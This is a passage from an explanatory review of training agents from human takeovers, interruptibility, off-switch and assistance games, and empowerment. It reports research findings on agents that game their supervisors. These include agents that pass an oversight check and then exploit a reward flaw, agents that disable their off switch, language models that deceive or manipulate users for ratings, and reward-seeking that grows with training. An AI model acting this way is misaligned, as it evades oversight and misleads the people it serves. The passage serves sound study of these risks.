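The successful agent had a milder fault. People usually rescued the car by slowing down, and the agent copied this in normal driving, so it drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions.

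### Needing less help from the supervisor

Later methods try to learn more from each takeover. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the person's action a value of +1 and the agent's rejected action a value of −1. Ordinary Q-learning, with every reward set to zero, then spreads these values to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action one step before a situation whose best action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.99, and an action ten steps before it gets about 0.90. The agent can therefore learn from steps where nobody took over.

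Peng and colleagues' method assigns a reward of +1 to the person's action, so the agent can obtain it by driving as the person would. They also tried a seemingly simpler reward of +1 whenever the person was driving, and the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would always take over.

Takeovers became rare as the agent improved, and it then forgot some of what it had learned, such as how to pull away from a standstill. Drawing half of each training batch from takeovers fixed this. Removing random variation from the agent's actions helped too, because supervisors found a jittery car tiring to watch.

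Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, show the supervisor where the car will be over the next second if it carries on as it is. If the person takes over, the method assumes they would also prefer their action to the agent's at the next few points on the predicted path. Four points, or 0.4 seconds, worked best in the driving task. With fewer points the agent learned too little about the danger ahead, and with more it learned to apply corrections where they no longer made sense, like a driver who keeps swerving after passing a parked car.

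The table shows how often the finished agents completed a drive without help. The number of steps under human control measures the supervisor's effort, not how often the supervisor took over.

| Method | Result in its own paper | Human-controlled steps | Result in Cai and colleagues' test | Human-controlled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 83% | 8,316 of 30,000 | 11% | 6,300 of 10,000 |
| Proxy value propagation | 86% | 14,600 of 40,000 | 46% | 4,900 of 10,000 |
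| Predictive preference learning | 76% | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% | 2,900 of 10,000 |

The newest method clearly learns fastest in this comparison, but the older ones had much less training than in their own papers. Shorter training can't fully explain the difference, because Peng and colleagues gave HACO 40,000 steps with a keyboard in place of a steering wheel, and it completed only 14% of drives. The results seem to depend heavily on the supervisor and the equipment. Peng and Zhou worked on all three methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

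All three tests took place in simulators with supervisors whose only job was to watch. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign of approval, and acknowledge that this requires the supervisor to pay attention throughout training. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes other methods that make the same assumption and notes that such methods perform well only if the supervisor intervenes consistently. If the supervisor misses a mistake, the agent learns that the mistake was acceptable. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) adds that constant oversight is demanding and therefore hard to provide on a large scale.

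### Takeovers recorded on real roads

Drivers of production cars provide far more takeovers than any laboratory could, but of lower quality. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 recordings from such cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each covers the 30 seconds before and after a driver or safety tester took over. The cars' driving network learns by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, but imperfect corrections cause the same difficulty for both methods.

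Some drivers took over too late, and a network that copies them learns to react late. Others took over when the car's plan was fine, and copying them teaches the network to avoid a good manoeuvre. Ren and colleagues therefore generate alternatives to the recorded path. They move the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and add variations of the car's own candidate paths. A second network, trained on ordinary driving and on the takeovers, scores all the alternatives. The best one replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score is clearly higher.

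The researchers tested the results in simulated scenes rebuilt from other takeovers.

| Version of the driving network | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.9% | 86.9% | 42.6% |
| Trained to copy the recordings | 75.3% | 84.9% | 63.8% |
| Trained on the improved paths | 81.6% | 92.7% | 72.3% |

Copying drivers helped overall but made the car slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in. Replacing the recorded path more freely did not help, and success was about two percentage points lower with both restrictions removed.

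Success here meant passing automatic checks, mainly for collisions, so a car that braked early unnecessarily could still pass. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car. The gain is large enough to take seriously, but road tests need to confirm it.

Software can also do some of the supervision. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to give control back, while a person can still take over as a last resort. This should reduce the person's workload, but the person then has two learned systems to supervise and may be needed only when both have failed.

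### When an agent should ignore a takeover

The agent should not learn from every takeover, because some have nothing to do with how well it is performing. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for 0.6 points or fetch boxes from outside for 1 point. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore averages 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to prefer fetching boxes.

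The same thing can happen to a car choosing between two routes. Route A earns 10 points if the agent completes it, but half the time the driver takes over and the trip earns 0. Route B always earns 6. An agent that counts the takeovers values route A at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and picks B, while one that assumes nobody will interrupt it values route A at 10 and picks A.

The choice depends on the learning rule. Suppose the driver always takes over at the same junction on route A. The agent chooses to continue, which earns 10, but the driver pulls over, which earns 0. With no discounting, four common rules give these results.

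| Learning rule | How it values route A | Value | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best action available at the junction | 10 | A |
| Sarsa | By the actions that the car carried out at the junction | 5 | B |
| Safe-Sarsa | By the action the agent would have chosen at the junction | 10 | A |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward from whole trips | 5 | B |

Q-learning uses the formula from the motorway example, r + max Q(s′, a′). It takes the maximum over the next actions, so it doesn't matter that the driver sometimes picks a worse one. Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the next action taken, whether the agent or the driver chose it. Safe-Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's correction to Sarsa. Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and favour those that earn more, without evaluating individual actions.

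Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them. They proved that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. They also showed that an idealised agent, far more capable than any that a computer could run, can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense. So the ability to plan well doesn't by itself make an agent resist being switched off.

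The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa apply to problems small enough for a table of action values, and they require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. A driver who took over at the junction on every trip would break the second condition, because the agent would never learn what reward it gets for continuing. The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to deep reinforcement learning, which is used for problems too large for a table. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, rather than choosing actions by their values, can easily be made safe in this way.

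The result also depends on which action the computer records. At the junction, it must record that the car pulled over and earned 0. If it records the agent's intended action instead, continuing will appear to earn 10 on half the trips and 0 on the other half. Even Q-learning will then value route A at 5 and pick B. Changing one line of the logging code could therefore change how the agent responds to its supervisor.

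Whether the agent should pick route A depends on why the driver takes over. If the driver takes over because of a phone call, the takeovers have nothing to do with the route and the agent should ignore them. If the driver takes over because the agent speeds past a school, an agent that ignores takeovers will keep choosing route A and speeding, and the driver will have to step in on every other trip. Ignoring takeovers stops an agent from avoiding its supervisor, but it can also stop the agent from learning what the supervisor objects to.

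A designer could deal with this by recording the reason for each takeover and training the agent only on takeovers prompted by a mistake. The reasons appear to vary a great deal. In Ren and colleagues' recordings, about 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, and 22% concerned avoiding obstacles.

Ignoring takeovers is also wrong when the agent can predict them. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that someone switches off at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should prepare for the shutdown without resisting it, and they think this may need a completely different solution. A car that hands back control at a motorway exit has the same problem. If the agent plans as though it will drive forever, it may be in the overtaking lane when the driver has to take over.

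### Agents that work around their supervisor

An agent that takes account of overrides may do more than avoid a route. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied anything that changes an agent's action before it takes effect, including a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. Their model adds one term to ordinary reinforcement learning:

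P(a | π, s)

This term is the probability that action a is carried out in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Normally it is the probability that the policy picks a. Because the term depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks how the agent behaves in other situations before letting it act.

The researchers tested this with a small game in which the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or for real. In either place it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward.

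| | In simulation | For real |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task properly | 0 | 2 |
| Exploit the flaw | 1 | 3 |

If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops the real task and the agent scores −3.

Q-learning did not account for the supervisor. It chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in simulation, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Sarsa learned to avoid the real task, where the supervisor would stop it, and exploited the flaw in simulation for 1 point. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest score, which was to do the task properly in simulation, pass the check and then exploit the flaw in the real task. Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs.

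Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning's low score may make it the best of these agents, because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward is flawed. This is a good reason not to judge a learning method only by how much reward it earns under supervision. However, the game has just three situations, and its designers built in the flaw and a supervisor with a predictable blind spot. The game shows what the learning rules favour, but not how often a large network would find such a policy.

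Learning to ignore overrides can also cause problems, because the agent may ignore other interference with its actions. In another game, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning took the whisky but left its off switch alone, while Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. All three treated the supervisor and the whisky alike, as things that change the agent's actions. A car that learned to ignore its driver's takeovers might likewise keep planning as if a worn steering motor still worked perfectly.

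The designer can make Q-learning treat human interventions and motor faults differently by choosing which action the computer logs. If it logs the action carried out when a person intervenes, and the intended action when a motor fails, the learned values will account for the fault but not for the interventions. This works only if the designer knows whether a person or a fault changed the action, and when a car suddenly slows down, its computer may not be able to detect whether the driver or a brake fault caused it.

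### Fewer takeovers can mean less watching

Penalising takeovers seems a natural way to make an agent need less help, and HACO relies on it. But the number of takeovers depends on the person as well as the agent:

takeovers = mistakes × share that the person catches + unnecessary takeovers

Suppose an agent makes 10 dangerous mistakes a month and the driver catches 9 of them. With a penalty of 1 point per takeover, the agent scores −9. Drivers tend to become less attentive with experience, so the same driver may later catch only 3. The agent's score then rises to −3, although the agent drives no better and uncaught mistakes have risen from 1 to 7.

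Training strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before a higher score, whether or not the agent understands why. If takeovers are penalized, that behavior could be better driving, but it could also be long uneventful stretches that make the driver stop watching, or mistakes that are hard to see through the windscreen. A safer penalty would also cover mistakes nobody caught. The designer could look for these by having people review a random sample of recordings.

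Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern, which the state calls a disengagement. In the year to November 2025, test cars covered more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*. Journalists and companies have often used miles per disengagement to rank the companies.

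Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in a 2020 essay that this figure is a poor guide to whether a car is ready for the public. The criticism is sound, though Cruise had an obvious interest in how people judged its cars. A company can improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in. A company that wants its drivers to take over at the first doubt will look worse. If a car runs a red light and the safety driver doesn't notice, there is no disengagement to report.

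California changed its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, according to a background paper for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new reporting requirements that focus on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck. Hard braking has the advantage that a car can record it whether or not anyone is paying attention. Using the count as a reward would still be a bad idea, because an agent could lower it by braking too gently in an emergency.

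### Rewards from people the agent can influence

An agent can change a driver's preferences as well as the driver's attention. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues studied agents whose reward depends on a person's preferences when those preferences can shift. Their model treats the preferences as part of the state, as a car's speed would be, so the agent's actions can alter them.

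Suppose a driver rates gentle drives at 6 and fast drives at 4. After five fast drives the driver gets used to speed, and then rates fast drives at 9 and gentle ones at 2. Compared with an agent that always drives gently, an agent that always drives fast loses 2 points on each of the first five drives, or 10 in total, then gains 3 on each later drive, so it is ahead after four more drives. An agent that tries to maximise the driver's ratings over a year will therefore change the driver's taste, even if the driver would have objected on the first day.

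An agent that considers only the current drive has no reason to do this, since driving fast loses it 2 points today. Carroll and colleagues find that such short horizons can partly help. However, an agent may still change people by accident, and a short horizon makes it worse at tasks that need planning.

It is also hard to say which ratings should count, because the agent has made things worse by the driver's original taste but better by the new one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining an agent's objective, and all of them either allowed influence that people might not want or made the agent too cautious to be useful. A rule against ever changing someone's preferences would be too strict, since a driver may be glad to have discovered that a gentler style is more comfortable.

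Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the incentive on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as booking travel and giving personal advice. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better ratings. In the booking task, for example, they learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

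Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. A designer who checked a few ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how many real people would rate such answers highly, but the incentive to manipulate doesn't depend on that number being large.

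In many systems, the agent's reward during training reflects the scores of a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, rather than the user's opinion. The user arrives later and may want something different. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

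To separate the two goals, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used invented documents to train models to believe that their grader preferred one behaviour while their users or developers preferred another. They then measured how often the models took each side. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

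This was one run of one model, and companies normally add safety training before release, so the rate in released products may be quite different. The direction of the change is still concerning because it suggests that more training of this kind can make a model give more weight to its score and less to the interests of the people it works for.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that several motives closely related to seeking the grader's approval are at least about as plausible a result of training, and carry different risks. For example, a model might care about whether its developers keep using it, whatever score it receives on a particular task. Such a model could side with the user in a test like Højmark and colleagues' if it expected its developers to prefer that, and the test would not reveal this motive.

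## Objectives for an agent that does not know what the person wants

A grader's score is a fixed target, and the agent pursues it whether or not it matches what the person wants. Researchers have proposed two kinds of objective that don't fix the target in advance. One makes the person's reward function the agent's objective but leaves the agent uncertain what that function is. The other rewards the agent for preserving the person's influence over what happens, however the person uses it.

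### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an agent act in the same world, and after each step both receive the same reward:

R(s, u, a; θ)

Here s is the situation, u is the person's action, a is the agent's action and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible θ, and updates it as it watches the person act. The rest of the definition matches ordinary reinforcement learning, with probabilities for what happens next and a discount factor.

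Because the agent and the person share a reward, the agent does best by finding out what the person wants and helping them get it, which is different from copying the person's desires. For example, an agent that watches its user make coffee every morning should learn to bring the user coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

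Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that they value both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the items they make but gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

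*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses, however, that what an agent should learn from a person's action depends on the person's whole policy. Making one of each reveals a weak preference only if a person with a strong preference would have made two of the same. Someone who makes one of each out of habit will mislead a robot that infers a weak preference.

### Why an uncertain agent would ask first

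*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to a single decision. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. A computer agent that has drafted an email faces the same choice, since it can send the draft, discard it, or show it to its user.

Let U be the value to the user of sending the email, and let discarding it be worth 0. If the agent decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over the agent's beliefs. If it asks, a user who knows U and chooses correctly will send the email when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0) in every case, so

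gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the agent assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that sending the email is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20.

| Agent's choice | If the user wants it sent (80%) | If the user doesn't (20%) | Average |
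|---|---|---|---|
| Send at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Discard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show the draft | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Asking is worth 4 points more than sending at once, so the agent doesn't need a separate rule for asking. This agent treats an interruption as evidence about what the user wants, whereas a safely interruptible agent learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it.

The gain from asking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it disappears when the agent is certain. If the chance that the user wants the email sent is 95%, sending at once is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5.

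The calculation also assumes that asking takes none of the user's time. If we subtract 1 point for the time spent reading the draft, asking is worth 7 points, and if we subtract more than 4, the agent should send the email without asking. This is reasonable for routine messages, but it makes the agent's deference depend on how much it values the user's time.

### Users who make mistakes

Real users sometimes approve things they don't want and reject things they do. If the user errs with probability ε, asking about the email is worth

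0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

This equals 4, the value of sending at once, when ε is 1/3. If the user errs more often than that, the agent does better to send the email without asking. This threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident. With the 95% belief it is about 10%, and an agent that is certain would bypass a user who ever errs.

An agent is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But by the same reasoning, an agent that wrongly classifies an adult as unreliable would deny that adult an off switch too, so the user's ability to stop the agent depends on the agent's estimate of the user's reliability.

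In a milder kind of error, people go wrong mainly when little is at stake. The user allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the user and a larger β means a more erratic user. With β at 10, the user sends a good email 73% of the time and stops a bad one 88% of the time. Asking is then worth about 5.4, which is still more than sending at once. The argument does not require the user to learn, but the user's answer must depend on what they want, because a random answer gives the agent no information.

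*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the error rate to differ between good and bad actions. This matters for users who approve almost everything. Suppose a user approves every good email and stops only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. Asking is then worth 8 − 4 × 0.864, or about 4.5, which is only half a point more than sending at once. Subtracting a small amount for the user's time would make the agent stop asking. This user would indeed add little protection, but making the question easier to answer would be a better response than no longer asking it.

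Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. They acknowledge that in their model the user's answer is the agent's only source of information. An agent with another source, such as the user's old emails, might have a reason to disable its off switch, study the emails and then decide alone.

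### When the true goal is missing

An agent can be uncertain and still leave out the right answer. If it assigns zero probability to a user hating an email, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) showed how inferring a person's goal can go wrong. A simulated person stood in the centre of a small grid, trapped by four blocks that only the agent could move. The agent watched the person's moves, estimated which square they wanted to reach and moved blocks to help. The person reached the goal in all 100 trials when one of the agent's two candidate goals was correct, but in 55% when neither was.

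In the failures, the agent put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the agent no new information, so neither moved again. Making every square a candidate goal didn't help, because the agent was then too uncertain, and success was only 50%. The agent used a simple form of goal inference, and one that solved the full assistance game might have moved the block to learn more. But the result shows that adding candidate goals is not enough unless the agent can also act sensibly while unsure.

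*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that being unsure which reward function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. If some values can't be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there may be no true θ to find. This matters little for landing a spacecraft between two flags, but it matters more when an agent helps someone choose between a career and caring for a parent, because the person may not have a settled preference until they have chosen. The original definition also keeps θ fixed, so it doesn't account for drivers whose tastes change with experience.

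### When the agent knows things the user doesn't

The off-switch result assumes that the user knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and the agent has obtained code that works on only one version of the operating system. The user knows which version the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

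| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code would be worth −1 on average, while a user with version 2.0 agrees, because it would be worth +2. The average value over all users is 1.

The agent does better if it runs version 1.0 code without asking and checks with the user only about version 2.0 code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75, and no other policy does as well. So an agent that shares its user's goal can have a good reason to bypass the user, even if the user never makes a mistake.

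The natural remedy is for the agent to share what it knows. If it could tell the user which version the code was for, the user would make the right decision every time, for an average of (3 + 5)/4, or 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the user without any loss. But they also construct cases in which the agent defers less often when it is allowed limited communication, or when the user is given more information.

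This objection is likely to matter more as agents improve. An agent that has read thousands of files can't report everything it has seen in a form its user has time to read. A short summary will usually help, but it doesn't restore the original guarantee.

### Several users with different aims

With one user, the person and the agent want the same thing, so the person has no reason to mislead the agent. With several users, a person may have a reason to do so. Suppose two people share a car and the agent sets the temperature to the average of their requests. One person likes it at 20 degrees and the other at 24. If both are honest, the car will be at 22, but the first person can get 20 by asking for 16.

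*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that watches several people demonstrate what they want and then acts for the group. The paper adapts a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that, when people care little about the demonstrations themselves, any fixed rule for combining their wishes gives someone a reason to act strategically, unless the rule allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide. In one case simulated on a small grid, a person did better by giving a misleading demonstration.

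The theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. Some everyday problems are easier. If three people share the car and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal, an agent that picks the middle request gives nobody a reason to exaggerate.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to make people experience the results of their demonstrations as they give them. The passenger who asks for 16 degrees to influence the agent would have to sit in a cold car. They found that this reduces the incentive to mislead, but someone must still decide how much each person's wishes should count. An agent that maximises the total reward may leave one person very unhappy, while one that prioritises whoever is worst off may deny everyone else large benefits.

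### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used the block-building video game Minecraft to create an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Only the person sees the blueprint of a house, and the assistant must infer the design from what the person builds. Both earn 1 point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point when either makes a mistake.

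Ordinary deep reinforcement learning failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

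AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Its network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and estimates which of the assistant's actions look promising and how well the task is going. A planning program uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one, much as the chess program AlphaZero does.

The researchers also needed a simulated builder to train the assistant with. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included an experienced player as an assistant, and compared eight simulated builders. After ten minutes alone, real people had completed 80% of a house. A builder that only imitated the recordings had completed 41%, while builders trained only to earn reward had completed 99% or more. One that combined imitation with planning reached 75%, and the researchers chose it to train the assistant.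 The purely reward-driven builders, which assume a rational user, were unrealistic and also produced the worst-performing assistants.

The researchers then compared their assistant with two others that they trained similarly to today's language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, as a coding assistant predicts the next line of code. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. The table shows the results with the simulated builder.

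| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the builder about 65 actions, and the others saved about 4 or 5. The imitating assistant learned from only the assisted half of the 18 sessions, so more examples might have narrowed the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a chatbot's answers. They explain that people find it hard to judge a single move in Minecraft. The comparison therefore doesn't show that assistance games beat the full training process behind chatbots.

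Sixteen people then built a house with each kind of help, in a balanced order and after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed that when they corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself.

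These results are encouraging, but a Minecraft house has a definite right answer. The training program could score every block against the blueprint, even though the assistant couldn't see it. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using another model to judge whether the agent has completed the user's task. They expect this to discourage deception because the judge would be given the task, so the agent would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. The agent could still learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, however, which is a problem that reward-seeking models already have. They also suggest scoring code with tests that the user can't see, which avoids this problem to the extent that the tests are good.

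### Measuring a person's influence

Empowerment takes a different approach, because the agent doesn't need to work out the person's goal. It measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is what the person does over the next few steps, S′ is the situation afterwards, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information, I(A; S′), is how much learning what the person did would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum runs over all the ways the person could choose their actions.

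If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. A driver at a junction with four open roads has 2 bits of empowerment. If roadworks close two of them, the driver has 1 bit. If all four are open but the car ignores the steering wheel and picks a road at random, the driver has 0 bits, even though the car could end up on any of the four.

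Du and colleagues used this measure to train assistants. They added it to whatever else the agent should care about, such as avoiding collisions:

reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

In the grid where goal inference often failed, an agent rewarded for empowerment freed the person every time. The person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the agent inferred the goal from a short, correct list. The extra steps seem justified when the list might be wrong, but unnecessary when the goal is obvious.

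Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow for use with real people, so the experiment with people used a faster substitute. The computer simulates ten random continuations from the current state and measures how widely the final positions vary. Twenty people played Lunar Lander with a copilot trained with this measure as a bonus and with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of attempts with the bonus and 17% without.

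The copilot's reward in both cases also depended on landing at the right site, so the study shows that the bonus helped when added to that reward, but not whether it would work alone. The person and the copilot controlled the same craft, so the bonus rewarded the copilot when the craft was easy to control, without distinguishing the person's influence from the copilot's. Players tended to report more control with the bonus, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Some said the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their own sideways control.

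When c was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. This is a basic weakness of the objective, since people often want to do things that leave them with fewer options, such as landing.

### Learning to estimate influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, a version of empowerment that measures how much influence the person has when acting as they currently do, rather than the most influence they could have. For example, an assistant gets no reward for making reverse gear available to a driver who never uses it.

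The method trains networks to predict which future situations are likely, both with and without the person's latest action as input. If knowing the action improves the prediction, the action made a difference, and the agent receives a reward based on the improvement. The agent can learn from experience, without a list of goals or a formula for how people choose.

The paper also proves that effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward if the person can reach every situation, the agent looks far enough ahead, and people's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations. The last condition is hard to accept for most uses. For example, it gives a driver's home and a ditch equal weight as goals, although drivers want to reach home much more often.

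The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. The partner was a network trained to imitate people. These are the average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
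| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen, but neither of the alternatives clearly beat an assistant that acted at random. In one example, the empowerment assistant followed its partner's lead. It waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although finishing a second pot that was nearly full might have been quicker.

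No real people took part in these tests. The researchers warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, having a child reduces a family's choice of holidays, but nobody would want an assistant that discouraged them from having children. Reversing the sign of the reward would produce an agent that tries to reduce someone's influence, such as a political opponent's.

### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

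Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants that suggest how to continue a program. They reasoned that routine code is easy to predict, so writing it gives programmers little influence over the result. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

To find that point, they used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of an existing program was. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above 2^(−η). In their user study η was 4, which makes the threshold about 6%. The method needs only existing code, not ratings from people.

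Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version that could suggest at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, with a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 44 | 82 |
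| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People liked the assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less. They might also have liked a simpler assistant with shorter suggestions, but the study didn't include one. But in tests with a simulated programmer, the trained assistant led to more correct programs than versions with a limit of 10 tokens, so brevity alone doesn't explain its benefits. The study used a small, older model and only competition-style problems. Everyday software is more varied, and Ellis and colleagues say it may need a better way to estimate what is predictable.

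They also suggest that future agents could infer when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. This is riskier than completing a line of code, because a predictable action can still be important. Someone who has just drafted an email will usually send it, but the students who used OpenClaw still wanted to see their drafts before they were sent. An agent built this way would need a separate safeguard for actions that people can't undo.

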